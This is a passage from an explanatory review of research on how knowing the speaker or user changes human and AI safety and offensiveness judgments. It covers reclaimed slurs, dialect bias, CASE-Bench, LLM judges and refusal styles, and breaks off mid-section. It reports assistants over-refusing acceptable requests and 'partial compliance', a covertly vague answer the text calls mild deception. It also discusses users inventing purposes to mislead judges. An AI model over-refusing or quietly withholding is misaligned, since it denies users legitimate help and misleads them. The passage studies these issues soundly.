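Vocabulary is a weak guide to race. Among people who had reported their race in a survey, the correlation between the dialect program's estimate for a tweet and its writer being African American was only 0.21. But the classifiers' scores for these people's tweets also differed by reported race. The classifier trained on Davidson's data gave tweets by African Americans an average 20.0% chance of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white people. This comparison doesn't depend on the dialect program, but it does assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in both groups, an assumption Sap and colleagues acknowledge for their tests in general.

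### Telling annotators the dialect or race

Sap and colleagues tested whether information about the writer changes labels, using Mechanical Turk workers and 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. One group of workers saw only the tweet. Another also saw which dialect the program had detected, and a third saw the tweet with the writer's likely race, which the researchers had inferred from the dialect. Five workers in each group rated each tweet on whether it offended them and whether it could offend anyone. The researchers counted "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0.

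The results for tweets in African American English were:

| What workers saw besides the tweet | Offensive to you: yes / maybe / no | Mean | Offensive to anyone: yes / maybe / no | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% / 13% / 61% | 0.33 | 43% / 25% / 32% | 0.55 |
| Dialect | 23% / 13% / 64% | 0.30 | 33% / 23% / 44% | 0.44 |
| Likely race | 18% / 15% / 67% | 0.25 | 30% / 28% / 41% | 0.44 |

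Either piece of information lowered the mean rating for "offensive to anyone" from 0.55 to 0.44. Only the information about race had a statistically significant effect on ratings of offence to the workers themselves.

Besides learning who was speaking, workers in these two groups read that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and that a reclaimed form of the n-word and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in African American English or from Black speakers. Workers in the race group also saw examples with the answers filled in, including a Black writer's tweet that used the reclaimed slur and was marked as not toxic. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of information about the writer and a rule for using it. A fourth group that received the rule but no information about individual writers would have helped to separate the two effects.

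The three groups had different people in them, 110 without the extra information, 143 with the dialect and 81 with the race. Those 81 workers must have given 6,755 answers to each question, or about 83 each, so a few unusually tolerant people could have shifted the average. Sap's team reports an ordinary t test, which doesn't account for this if it treats every answer as independent.

The weak connection between dialect and race matters less here than in the study of existing labels. A worker who believes that a writer is Black may judge the tweet differently whether or not the belief is true, so the experiment can show that beliefs about the writer affect judgments. It can't show that the new labels were more accurate, because some workers probably received wrong information and nobody knew what the writers had meant.

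### Whether annotators were trying not to seem prejudiced

About three quarters of the workers were white. Sap and colleagues suggest that some of them may have given milder ratings because they didn't want to seem prejudiced. If so, a worker could find a tweet just as offensive as before but hesitate to say so about a Black writer.

The results are compatible with that worry, because personal offence fell significantly only when the page described the writer as likely Black, which is when a worker would feel most exposed. But the same result would appear if workers sincerely understood the tweets differently. Workers also had a practical reason to follow the researchers' hints, since the instructions for the race group warned that people whose answers were "very different from what we're looking for" might get fewer tasks in future.

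A useful test would be to tell some workers that a tweet with a reclaimed slur probably came from a white writer. If workers use this information to interpret the word, they should give the tweet higher offensiveness ratings than workers who are told nothing about the writer. There would be less reason to expect this difference if workers were instead trying to seem unprejudiced towards Black writers, although they might also condemn a white writer's slur for appearances.

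*AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks* (Davidson, 2025) describes an experiment that avoids some of these problems. Each of 1,854 American adults saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to violate a policy against hateful conduct. The posts varied randomly in wording, topic, number of likes and the writer's apparent identity. Some accounts were anonymous, and the others had a name and photograph suggesting a Black or white man or woman. A post could contain one of several slurs, including a reclaimed form of the n-word.

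Participants had to choose one post from each pair, so they couldn't give milder ratings to everything. Race was one of several details that changed between posts, which made the purpose of the study harder to guess. The policy they read didn't mention reclaimed slurs, so any allowance they made for Black writers came from their own ideas about who may use a word.

This paper analyses how long people took to choose between two posts. They took 4.5 seconds longer when both posts contained the same slur or neither contained one, an increase of about 40% on the median time. They apparently relied on the slur when it distinguished the posts and otherwise had to look harder at other details.

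The evidence on the effect of race comes from comparing the participants with AI models that judged the same kind of posts. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o took the writer's race into account for racist language and reclaimed slurs, and used context much as human annotators did. This suggests that people use information about the speaker even when they aren't told to. It can't show what they privately thought, because someone who suspects a test of prejudice can choose the white writer's post whatever they actually think.

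### The same text with two imagined authors

Annotators who belong to the group that a slur targets have less reason to worry about seeming prejudiced against that group. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, recruited six transgender and non-binary annotators through the LGBTQ network Queer in AI. To create the items, the researchers picked 109 tweets with potentially harmless uses of a slur, written by users whose profiles listed non-binary pronouns, and replaced the slur with different LGBTQ slurs.

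Two annotators judged each resulting text twice, first assuming that its author belonged to the group the slur refers to and then assuming that the author did not. They labelled 15.5% of the texts harmful when they assumed an in-group author and 82.4% when they assumed an out-group author. The wording and the annotators were the same in both conditions, so neither can explain the difference.

The definition of harm can explain part of the gap of 67 percentage points. Dorn and colleagues gave annotators eleven criteria, and nine applied only to acts by "an outgroup member", such as using a slur pejoratively or stereotyping a minority. The other two, causing reasonable fear of injury and defending an oppressive system such as sexism, applied to any author. An annotator who followed these instructions exactly would have had to excuse an in-group author for most of what counted as harmful from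 an outsider. The gap therefore reflects both the annotators' views and the rule they received, and the study can't separate the two.

The choice of texts probably added to the gap. The original tweets were all potentially harmless uses by non-binary people, and many would make little sense coming from anyone else. One writer used a slur in wishing for another coworker like themselves. An outsider would be unlikely to write this except to mock someone. A random sample of posts with slurs would include open attacks, which annotators might call harmful regardless of who wrote them.

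Dorn's team also removed 88 texts that one annotator judged harmful and the other did not. The two annotators agreed on 83% of texts when they imagined an in-group author and 69.5% when they imagined an out-group author, though it isn't clear whether these figures include the removed texts. Imagining an outsider made the judgment harder, perhaps because the annotators also had to imagine why an outsider would write the text.

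### Disagreement within the groups

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked a similar pair of questions without a definition that mentions the author's group. They collected 100 texts for each of three words: the n-word, the f-word (here a slur for gay men) and the b-word (an insult for women). Black annotators judged the n-word texts, LGBTQIA+ annotators the f-word texts and women the b-word texts. For each text, they said whether they would want a moderation system to report it as hate speech if the author was in-group, and then if the author was out-group.

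Only 21 people took part, and the paper is inconsistent about how many annotated each word. One passage gives six annotators for the f-word and nine for the b-word, while another reverses those numbers. Both give six for the n-word. The paper's totals of 3,600 possible answers for the f-word and 5,400 for the b-word fit the first version, since each annotator had six required questions about each of 100 texts, or 600 answers.

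Annotators within each group disagreed widely. The highest alpha for any question was 0.33, for whether a use of the b-word was derogatory. Alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 for reporting a text by an in-group author, and −0.06, slightly worse than chance, for reporting an out-group author's use of the n-word. That last value may be low partly because most annotators wanted such posts reported, since alpha can be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer.

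Some disagreements came from context that the author's identity doesn't supply. Two people gave different labels to a retweet that called women the b-word and said they "want a lemonade moment so bad", because one connected it with the singer Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. In interviews, some annotators also disagreed about who counts as in-group. A trans interviewee didn't reclaim the f-word because they saw it as reclaimed mostly by gay men.

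Chance's team wanted the annotators' personal views and gave them no training. Dorn's annotators had a shared definition and agreed more often, though the two teams' figures aren't directly comparable. So a project can recruit people from the affected group and still get several opinions about the same word. In a separate 2022 study, Sap and others found that annotators' beliefs also affect how they rate African American English.

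Chance and colleagues then compared their annotators with Perspective. For each text, they took the share of annotators who would report it and subtracted Perspective's score for "identity attack", an attack on someone because of their group. They averaged the size of these differences:

distance = average of |share who would report − Perspective's score|

| Word | Distance if the author is in-group | Distance if the author is out-group |
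|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| All three | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Over all the texts, Perspective's scores were closer to what annotators wanted for out-group authors than for in-group authors. Chance's team concludes that Perspective in effect treats authors as outsiders. But the difference comes entirely from the n-word. Without it, the average distance between Perspective's scores and the ones annotators wanted is about 0.25 for in-group authors and 0.26 for out-group authors.

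These distances also give a minimum for how much the imagined author affected the annotators. Perspective gives a text the same score for every author, so if its average distance from one set of judgments is 0.42 and from the other is 0.14, the two sets must differ by at least 0.28 on average. For the n-word, then, changing the imagined author changed the share of annotators who would report a text by at least 28 percentage points on average. For the other two words, the minimums are only 1 and 4 points, but the real differences may be larger.

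Chance and colleagues reach a different view of the three words through another analysis, in which they trained a program to predict the annotators' decisions and counted how often it used each piece of information. They conclude that the author's group mattered more for the b-word and f-word, and that whether a use was derogatory mattered more for the n-word. However, the count doesn't measure the size of an effect, so the distances are better evidence of effect size.

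With six annotators, one person's vote moves the share by 17 percentage points. The team recruited through professional networks for people in AI and says that the results don't generalise to whole communities. A few people are enough to show that members of a group disagree, but not to establish what most Black, LGBTQIA+ or female social media users would want. Jigsaw will close Perspective at the end of December 2026, after which the study's comparison with it will no longer apply to new posts.

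### Quotation and the hearer's reaction

A person who quotes a slur may be reporting an attack, so Goffman's distinction between the animator and the principal should matter to annotators. Dorn's results partly support this. Annotators were less likely to see harm in an out-group author's text if it quoted a slur, recalled someone using it, discussed the word or objected to an insult. They were also less certain about such texts. For these uses, they gave 221 "uncertain" answers for out-group authors and 82 for in-group authors. When an in-group author recalled someone's use of a slur, annotators never judged the text harmful.

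Chance's team found signs of a different pattern for the n-word. When a text quoted it, annotators were more likely to change their decision depending on the author's group, which suggests that some of them object to an outsider repeating the word at all. The result wasn't statistically significant. It would still make sense for a guideline to have separate rules for quoting different slurs, because people find some less acceptable to repeat than others.

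A slur can still hurt when the listener knows the speaker means well. PsyPost's *when reclaiming derogatory language goes wrong* describes an experiment in which people listened to short audio clips containing slurs. Their facial expressions showed similar levels of negative emotion across the scenarios, even when the setting implied that the speaker was being playful or supportive. The clips didn't increase the listeners' internalised homophobia or reduce their sense of personal power.

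The listeners weren't labelling posts, and someone can flinch at a word and still decide that its speaker did nothing wrong. But the experiment gives defenders of text-only labels a reasonable argument that the speaker's identity may matter less than critics expect when a label is meant to predict whether a word will upset people. The hearer's immediate reaction can't settle whether the writer abused someone. Sap's team asked workers separately about their own offence and other people's, but neither question was about whether the writer was abusive.

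### When belonging to the group is no excuse

A Black writer can abuse another Black person, and a gay man can use a slur to humiliate another gay man. If annotators learn only that the author belongs to the same group, they may excuse abuse they would otherwise have recognised. Sap's instructions created this risk by describing certain words as harmless from Black speakers without mentioning their target. Some of the tweets in African American English that received lower ratings may have been attacks. The published averages don't show how many, because the team had no independent record of which tweets were abusive.

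Dorn's annotators still called some in-group texts harmful, more often when the text used the slur for someone else or for a group, or used it sarcastically. They did so even though the definition they were given offered few grounds for blaming an in-group author. Chance and colleagues likewise found that when annotators considered a text derogatory, the author's group made little difference to whether they wanted it reported, although this result also fell short of statistical significance.

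These findings suggest that annotators need to know the target as well as the speaker. Suppose a man calls himself a slur in one post and uses it in another to threaten a neighbour. His identity is the same in both, so the label "in-group author" alone doesn't distinguish them. A platform also can't verify most users' identities, and some will lie about theirs. Chance and colleagues oppose having programs guess who belongs to a group, because the same programs could support surveillance.

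### Language models that know who is speaking

Dorn and colleagues tested whether three language models, all now old, could use the information about authors that their annotators used. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 initially caught 97% of the in-group texts that annotators considered harmful, but only 18% of the texts it flagged were harmful. Since 15.5% of in-group texts were harmful, this was hardly better than flagging everything. Telling the models that the author was in-group helped little. Worked examples with explanations helped GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA 2 more, but most of their flags on in-group texts were still wrong.

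Larger models do better in some settings. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (Davidson, 2025) compared models with the 1,854 participants who had judged invented posts. The more advanced models took context into account and made decisions close to the participants'. Biases towards particular groups and words persisted, however, especially in smaller models, and some models responded strongly to visual signs of identity. A model that closely agrees with people can still treat groups unfairly, because it can also reproduce people's prejudices.

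*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general models, including GPT-4o, and four moderation systems on the 300 texts from Chance's earlier study. The systems classified each slur as reclaimed or derogatory, and Chance and Chang compared the results with the annotators' majority labels. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three words. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero.

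Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language that Black communities have reclaimed. The scores for the n-word are weaker evidence of this than they appear, because the annotators disagreed with one another. When Chance's team counted both types of reclamation as one, alpha for the n-word was −0.025, about what random answers would produce. With so little agreement, the majority vote of six annotators depends partly on who happened to take part, and even a perfect system would struggle to predict it. The annotators also answered as if the author were in-group, but the task definition for the AI systems doesn't include that assumption.

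Some failures don't depend on close votes. WildGuard, a filter built mainly for conversations with chatbots, flagged every text that the annotators considered reclaimed. Its verdict did not help a moderator tell reclaimed uses from insults.

Chance and Chang also tried adding definitions or exceptions to the systems' instructions. When they told ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, that reclaimed language doesn't violate the policy, its average estimate of the chance of a violation fell by 13 percentage points for reclaimed texts and 6 points for derogatory ones. The change improved the model's overall score at finding reclaimed uses but made it more likely to let real insults through. Sap's experiment doesn't show whether human annotators make the same mistake when they learn that some words are harmless from Black speakers.

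A model can react to an author's identity even when nobody states it. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* describes tests in which language models read text in African American English but weren't told the speaker's race. The models associated these speakers with negative stereotypes and assigned them less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard American English. A model judge that sees only the words of a post may therefore judge the writer by dialect, even if the project removed names and photographs to prevent this kind of bias.

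## Safety judgments when the user and purpose are described

The safety of an AI assistant's answer is harder to judge than that of a public post, because it depends partly on what the user does with the answer. An explanation of how burglars recognise an empty house is useful both to a family going on holiday and to a burglar. Annotators who label such answers rarely learn who the user is or why they asked.

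Several teams have tested how much this matters by adding descriptions of the user or the purpose to requests. Some asked people for their judgments, and others asked a language model. The model's judgments show how models respond to such descriptions, but not what people would think.

### Contextual integrity

The best-known of these experiments takes its idea of context from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. According to the theory, sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from, so no information is private or public in itself. For example, a patient with depression expects their doctor to tell a specialist about it, but would object if the doctor told their employer.

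The theory describes each flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it moves, such as confidentiality or consent. Changing any of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. There is some evidence that people judge privacy this way. In a 2016 study by Martin and Nissenbaum, cited in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023), the actor, the type of information and its use explained Mechanical Turk workers' privacy preferences better than the workers' own traits did.

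People find it harder to pick these details out of ordinary writing. *Analyzing Privacy Policies Using Contextual Integrity Annotations* (2018) compared crowdworkers' majority-vote annotations of companies' privacy policies with an expert's. The crowd correctly labelled 89% of the types of information but only 60% of the terms and 43% of the senders. Most of the errors were omissions. An annotator may therefore miss a relevant fact even when it is in the text.

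The theory doesn't fit chatbots exactly. The assistant can count as the sender and the user as the recipient, but an explanation of how burglars choose houses isn't about any particular person. People are also still working out what an assistant may tell a stranger, whereas doctors and patients have long-established norms for what they may share. Two annotators can therefore agree on every detail of a setting and still disagree about the norm.

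### The same request in two settings

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to test safety judgments. It pairs each of 450 requests from SORRY-Bench, an existing collection of harmful-looking requests, with a safe and an unsafe setting, for a total of 900 items. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, about 21 crowdworkers judged each item, and the majority decided its label.

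One of the milder requests asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, turned it into a conversation in which the user is studying how fan and parody accounts imitate celebrities. The unsafe setting below is invented to match:

| | Safe setting | Unsafe setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | An AI assistant | An AI assistant |
| Recipient | A student on a social media marketing course | Someone who wants money from a singer's fans |
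| Subject | A famous singer | The same singer |
| Information | How accounts imitate the singer's style | The same |
| Terms | For discussion in class | For an account that fans will take for the real one |

The request and the answer are the same in both columns, but most people who saw the settings would probably call the answer safe in the first column and unsafe in the second.

Small groups of annotators give unstable results. If half of all possible annotators would call an item safe, the share who do so in a group of three will typically differ from 50% by 29 percentage points (one standard deviation), compared with 11 points in a group of 21. Sun's team chose the number of annotators with a power analysis, which calculates in advance how many people a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

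The setting had a statistically significant effect on people's judgments (p < 0.0001) in a z test, which compares two averages or proportions. Sun and colleagues call the effect substantial, and they write in their summary for non-specialists that people judge safety "very differently depending on the situation". But the p value doesn't measure the size of the change. With 21 votes on each of 450 requests, there are about 9,450 votes for the safe settings and as many for the unsafe ones. If the test compared these two sets and treated every vote as independent, a difference of three percentage points would have been enough to produce that p value.

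Zheng, Morgan and colleagues later built their conversations from 398 of the 450 requests, using harmless purposes based on settings that annotators had validated. This suggests, as a rough estimate, that most annotators considered an answer acceptable in the safe version of at least 398 requests, or 88%, although all 450 look harmful on their own.

People who judged these items also knew more than an annotator of real conversations would. The researchers wrote each setting to be either safe or unsafe, and many settings must have made the expected answer fairly obvious. The experiment shows that people change their judgments when the purpose is clear. Real users often explain their purpose only partly or not at all, and a partial explanation may change judgments less.

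The *CASE-Bench* repository describes data files that preserve far more than Founta's public file does. They contain every individual vote, the share of people who chose "safe", and the setting, with each detail under its own heading. Requests about crimes against children are an exception, labeled "unsafe" in every setting, apparently because Sun's team kept SORRY-Bench's rule for them. Those labels therefore can't show whether the setting would have changed anyone's judgment.

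### How well models matched people

Stanford AIMS Lab lists how often seven models from 2023 and 2024 gave the same verdict as the human majority. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most often, at 89%, followed by Llama 3 70B at 86%. GPT-4o agreed least often, at 78%, behind the smaller GPT-4o mini at 81%. Sun and colleagues found the mismatches especially noticeable when commercial models judged requests in safe settings, which means the models objected to answers that people considered acceptable.

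These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many requests had a different majority label in each setting. Let *f* be the share that did. A model that ignores the setting gives the same verdict twice, so it gets exactly one of the two versions right whenever the label changes. Its best possible score is:

highest score without using the setting = 1 − f / 2

A model that ignored the settings could score 85% if 30% of requests changed label, but only 50% if every request did. In the second case, a score of 85% would be good evidence that the model was using the settings. A fairer measure would count how often a model gets both versions of a request right.

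### Changing one fact at a time

Sun's settings differ in several ways at once, so they don't show whether people responded to the asker, the purpose or the terms. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) describes safety-filter training data in which paired items differ in only one respect. Human reviewers judge each item separately and then check how the two judgments relate.

In one example, a user sends a photograph of a damaged lifting sling, a strap for hoisting heavy loads. If the user plans to lift something with it, the filter should warn them. If they want to use the sling in a lesson with no load on it, the filter should allow the answer. A second photograph shows a part of the sling with no visible damage, but the filter should still advise a user who plans a lift to check the whole sling.

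The team combines two photographs and two purposes to measure whether the effect of the purpose depends on the picture. Let f be 1 if the item carries the risk label and 0 if it doesn't:

interaction = (f for damaged part, lifting − f for damaged part, lesson) − (f for other part, lifting − f for other part, lesson)

For the sling, this is (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. An interaction of 0 would mean that changing the purpose had the same effect with either picture. The lesson makes the answer safer only because of what the photograph shows, so a project can't give purposes a fixed weight, such as lowering every risk score for requests made "for a lesson".

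### How users react to refusals

An assistant that considers a request risky has options besides a full answer and a flat refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how people react to five kinds of response: a full answer, a direct refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of a safer topic, and "partial compliance". In partial compliance, the assistant gives general information, leaves out anything the user could act on, and doesn't tell the user that this is a refusal.

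The 480 participants each played a user in eight short exchanges, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings. The team gave them neutral requests, half with a harmless motive and half with a harmful one. In one, the user asks for classic jokes, either as a humorist collecting material for a light-hearted coffee table book or as someone who wants to rework the jokes to offend certain groups. Before the study, six annotators had checked the motives, and the team kept only pairs on which at least five agreed.

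Participants preferred full answers whichever motive they had. All four kinds of refusal lowered their ratings, but partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Motive explained almost none of the differences in ratings. The best predictor was how well participants said the response matched their expectations. However, they rated this at the same time as everything else, and someone annoyed by a refusal may give low marks on every question.

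Sun's annotators judged requests as outsiders, while Zheng's participants played the user who wanted the answer. This difference may explain why the two results seem to contradict each other. A user with bad intentions is also happier to get what they asked for, and participants playing users with harmful motives reacted worse to refusals than those playing users with harmless ones.

More surprisingly, the motive also made little difference to participants' ratings of whether the response was ethically appropriate. One reason may be that the team had screened every response for harmful content. A list of harmless old jokes is still harmless when the user has bad intentions, so participants had little to object to. The team also couldn't check whether participants kept to their roles, and all of them lived in the United States. The study is good evidence about how refusals feel to users, but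 it can't show that motives are irrelevant to safety.

Zheng's team defines partial compliance as a deliberately vague answer that appears cooperative. Some participants may have liked it because they didn't notice that the chatbot was withholding something. A safety guideline that favors such answers would reward a mild form of deception.

The same paper tested reward models, whose scores did change with the user's motive. For requests like the one about jokes, most models gave the highest scores to full or partial answers when the motive was harmless and to refusals when it was harmful. They often scored partial compliance lowest among the refusals. On harmful-looking requests from CASE-Bench, two models ranked the full answer first regardless of motive, so systems trained with different reward models could learn different behaviors.

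### Model judges and vulnerable users

A harmless purpose can make an answer safer, but facts about the user can make ordinary advice dangerous. Skipping breakfast to lose weight poses little risk for most healthy adults but can be a serious risk for someone who takes insulin. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of case with a model as the judge.

The study used 48 questions that anyone might ask about health and money, based on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems that made one another worse, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions but received no information about the clients.

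OpenAI's o3 scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It did this once for a generic user and again with a client's profile in view. The average scores were roughly:

| User | Judge without the profile | Judge with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low vulnerability | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium vulnerability, money | 5 | 5 |
| Medium vulnerability, health | 5 | 4 |
| High vulnerability | 5 | 3 |

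For the most vulnerable clients, the rating of the same advice fell from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe". The drop appeared for all three assistants and for both subjects. Scores for clients with low vulnerability stayed the same or rose, so the longer prompt did not simply make o3 rate more harshly.

In a second experiment, users included one, three or five facts about themselves in the question so that the assistant could adapt its answer. For highly vulnerable users, the score with the profile rose from 3 to almost 4 but stayed about a point below the score without it. The five facts that people said they would be most likely to mention mostly matched the five that professionals considered most important, with an average overlap of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for money. The team had expected users to leave out the most important facts.

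All of these scores come from o3, and Kempermann's team didn't compare them with the judgments of doctors or financial advisers. A profile full of hardships may lead a model to mark advice down for risks that an expert would consider minor. The team also acknowledges that the scores depend on the wording of the judge's instructions. The results show that o3 scores advice differently when it is given a description of a vulnerable user, but not whether the advice would have harmed such people. The team recommends having experts assess that before anyone makes firm claims about a particular assistant.

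### When model judges change their verdict

Kempermann's experiment depends on the judge using the information it receives. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether 13 model judges do this, including three built for safety. In their study, "context" means an explanation of an unfamiliar word or event in the request, not a description of the user.

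For one test, annotators wrote and labelled 194 English requests containing slang or references from after July 2024, which the models were unlikely to know. The models judged each request alone, with a correct explanation, or with an explanation from another request. Correct explanations raised the average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. The gain was 0.09 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, while Alibaba's Qwen3 did slightly worse. Irrelevant explanations had hardly any effect.

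In a second collection, of 779 items in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, correct explanations did not consistently help the judges. They kept the same verdict on more than 70% of the items whatever information they received. Alloula and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned most of the regional terms, and they found that judges changed their verdicts more often on requests with rare words.

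In these tests, the explanation doesn't change the correct label, so a judge that was right without it should give the same verdict with it. The tests are therefore better evidence that judges can learn a new word than that they neglect context.

A further experiment, in which the researchers changed the rules, gave a clearer result. In one version, any mention of self-harm counted as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. In another, even neutral information on a sensitive subject counted as unsafe. On the second collection, judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts but changed only about 5% on average, so they made at most a third of the necessary changes.

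The judges seem to have understood the new rules. When they were given the same rules but had to answer "category 1" or "category 2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", they followed the changes more than twice as well. Removing the original rules changed accuracy by no more than about two percentage points. Alloula's team concludes that judges mostly apply an idea of safety learned in training. A model judge may therefore not follow a project's policy on quotation, medical questions or professional users, even if the policy is carefully written.

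A safety judge can agree closely with human labels even if it ignores a change in the rule it is given. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) draws on a collection of 1,476 records of AI agents at work, which people labelled under both a strict and a lenient rule. The two labels differ for only about 10% of the records, so a judge that always applied the lenient rule perfectly would still agree with about 90% of the strict labels. To avoid this, the paper uses a sample in which half the records have different labels under the two rules.

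Newer AI judges don't always agree about whether an answer takes its situation into account. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) examines tests that present the same request once with a picture of a safe scene and once with a picture of an unsafe one. The researchers predicted that every pair of judges would agree on at least 85% of cases, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on 77%.

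LFM2.5-VL-3B, one of the small models tested, flagged a danger in 24.7% of the unsafe scenes and 26.0% of the safe ones. A human annotator who labelled some of its answers found similar rates, 22.7% and 27.3%. In a test with only unsafe scenes, the model would have appeared to notice a quarter of the dangers, although its warnings were unrelated to whether a scene was unsafe.

### Context that nobody can check

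In CASE-Bench's safe settings, a user described as a student is a student, because the researchers defined the setting that way. Outside the experiment, users can say they are students, and neither an annotator nor a model can check. An annotator who labels an answer "safe for a nurse" has judged an answer to a nurse, but a filter trained on that label will be applied to messages from anyone who claims to be one. Since anyone can type a false purpose, a company may decide to label requests as if no purpose were stated, so that nobody gains anything by inventing one.

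How much a stated purpose is worth depends on who states it. Let *h* be the share of people making a request who mean harm. Let *a* be the share of honest users who give a certain explanation, and *b* the share of harmful users who give the same one falsely. Among those who give it:

share who mean harm = h × b / (h × b + (1 − h) × a)

If *a* and *b* are equal, an annotator learns nothing about the user's honesty from the explanation. The explanation can even be evidence against the user. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people who make a request mean harm, and that 60 of them invent a respectable purpose, while 2,970 of the 9,900 honest users mention a real one. Then 60 of the 3,030 people who give an explanation mean harm, which is about 2%, compared with 1% of everyone who makes the request.

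But 98% of them are still honest, and ignoring what they say hurts them when it leads to a refusal. If every honest user loses the same amount from a refusal, answering everyone who gives the explanation does more good than harm as long as one harmful answer does less than about 50 times as much harm as one good answer does good. The jokes easily meet that condition. For information that could help someone kill many people, the benefit to any believable number of honest students would be too small to outweigh the harm. The argument for ignoring stated purposes is therefore strong for the most dangerous requests and weak for everyday ones, and a single rule for both would get some requests wrong.

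Zheng, Morgan and colleagues estimated what honest users lose. They gave 14 assistants the 398 harmful-looking requests with harmless purposes, first without the purpose and then with it. One model judge checked each answer against a list of what the user needed, and another scored its harmfulness from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as harmful. Four of the assistants scored as follows:

| Assistant | Need met, request alone | Need met, purpose stated | Harm score, request alone | Harm score, purpose stated |
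|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 46% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 63% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 52% | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 68% | 2.2 | 2.9 |

The researchers take the improvement as proof that the assistants had withheld information because they misread the user's intent. But some of it probably came simply from telling the assistants what to include. The researchers wrote each list with the harmless purpose in mind, and an assistant that doesn't know about the marketing course can't tell that the user needs a comparison of brand voices. Stating the purpose gives the assistant that information as well as helping it decide whether to answer, and the information is useful whether or not the assistant trusts the user.

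The harm scores give the other side only modest support. Most rose when the user stated a purpose, and they rose further in longer conversations where the user explained themselves, but every average stayed below 4. Part of that further rise comes from the scoring method, which takes the worst answer in each conversation, so longer conversations have more chances of a high score. The simulated users were all honest by design, so the study measures what honest people gain from an explanation but not how often dishonest people would give one. Alloula and colleagues similarly warn that a judge that adapts more readily to new information is also easier to mislead with false information.

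An assistant can sometimes avoid deciding whether to believe the user. *FalseReject* (2025) asked annotators whether answering for safe situations, with a clarification about unsafe ones, would serve a request better than a plain refusal. They could also choose "not sure", which let them record that the right answer depends on facts nobody has. However, the wording leans towards one answer, because annotators also had to say whether a blanket refusal could "miss opportunities for constructive engagement", and few people would deny that it could.

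The risk from users lying is also much smaller when the information makes an assistant more careful. Someone who falsely claims to take insulin will get more cautious advice about diet, which harms nobody else and gives them little reason to lie. If the assistant ignores the same statement from someone who does take insulin, its advice could injure them. An annotation project can therefore reasonably require more proof of facts that would loosen a safety judgment than of facts that would tighten it.

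*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) found that language models failed to meet safety standards specific to the user. Having the models reason through the problem first helped, but most were still inadequate. The test assumes that the assistant has the user's profile, and the paper notes that a model can't protect people this way if they never mention their circumstances.

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity also gives a reason to keep some of this information from annotators. A person who tells an assistant about their debts and illness wants advice, and may not expect a paid stranger to read the message and label the reply. Passing the message on changes who receives the information and on what terms, and under the theory such changes can make an acceptable flow of information unacceptable. Using invented clients, like those in Kempermann's study, avoids this problem,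 but nobody knows how closely they resemble the people who ask assistants for help.

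## Preference judgments when the asker's needs are described

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Is coffee good for you?" One answer lists antioxidants and mental alertness as benefits, while another is mostly about blood pressure. A healthy office worker might prefer the first, but someone with hypertension needs the second. The annotator choosing between the answers usually isn't the person who asked.

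### Questions that don't say who is asking

The coffee question comes from *Contextualized Evaluations* by Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), who examined how common such questions are among 3,580 requests from five collections that developers use to compare language models. Most of the requests came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. GPT-4o sorted the requests and could give each one several labels. It labeled 76% open-ended (many different answers would do), 27% closed-ended, 19% subjective, 18% incomplete ("What is the best team in the league?") and 2% ambiguous ("What is a transformer?").

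The best answer to an open-ended question doesn't always depend on who is asking, so a better measure is how many requests needed more context to be answered well. Three language models all classified 1,881 requests (53%) as needing it.

For these requests, the models wrote the missing context as follow-up questions with possible answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes." Each request had about nine questions on average. People who checked a sample considered 76% of the questions important and 90% of the sets of answers realistic. The invented needs were therefore mostly plausible, but nobody asked the people who had sent the requests what they wanted.

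### What changed when annotators knew the needs

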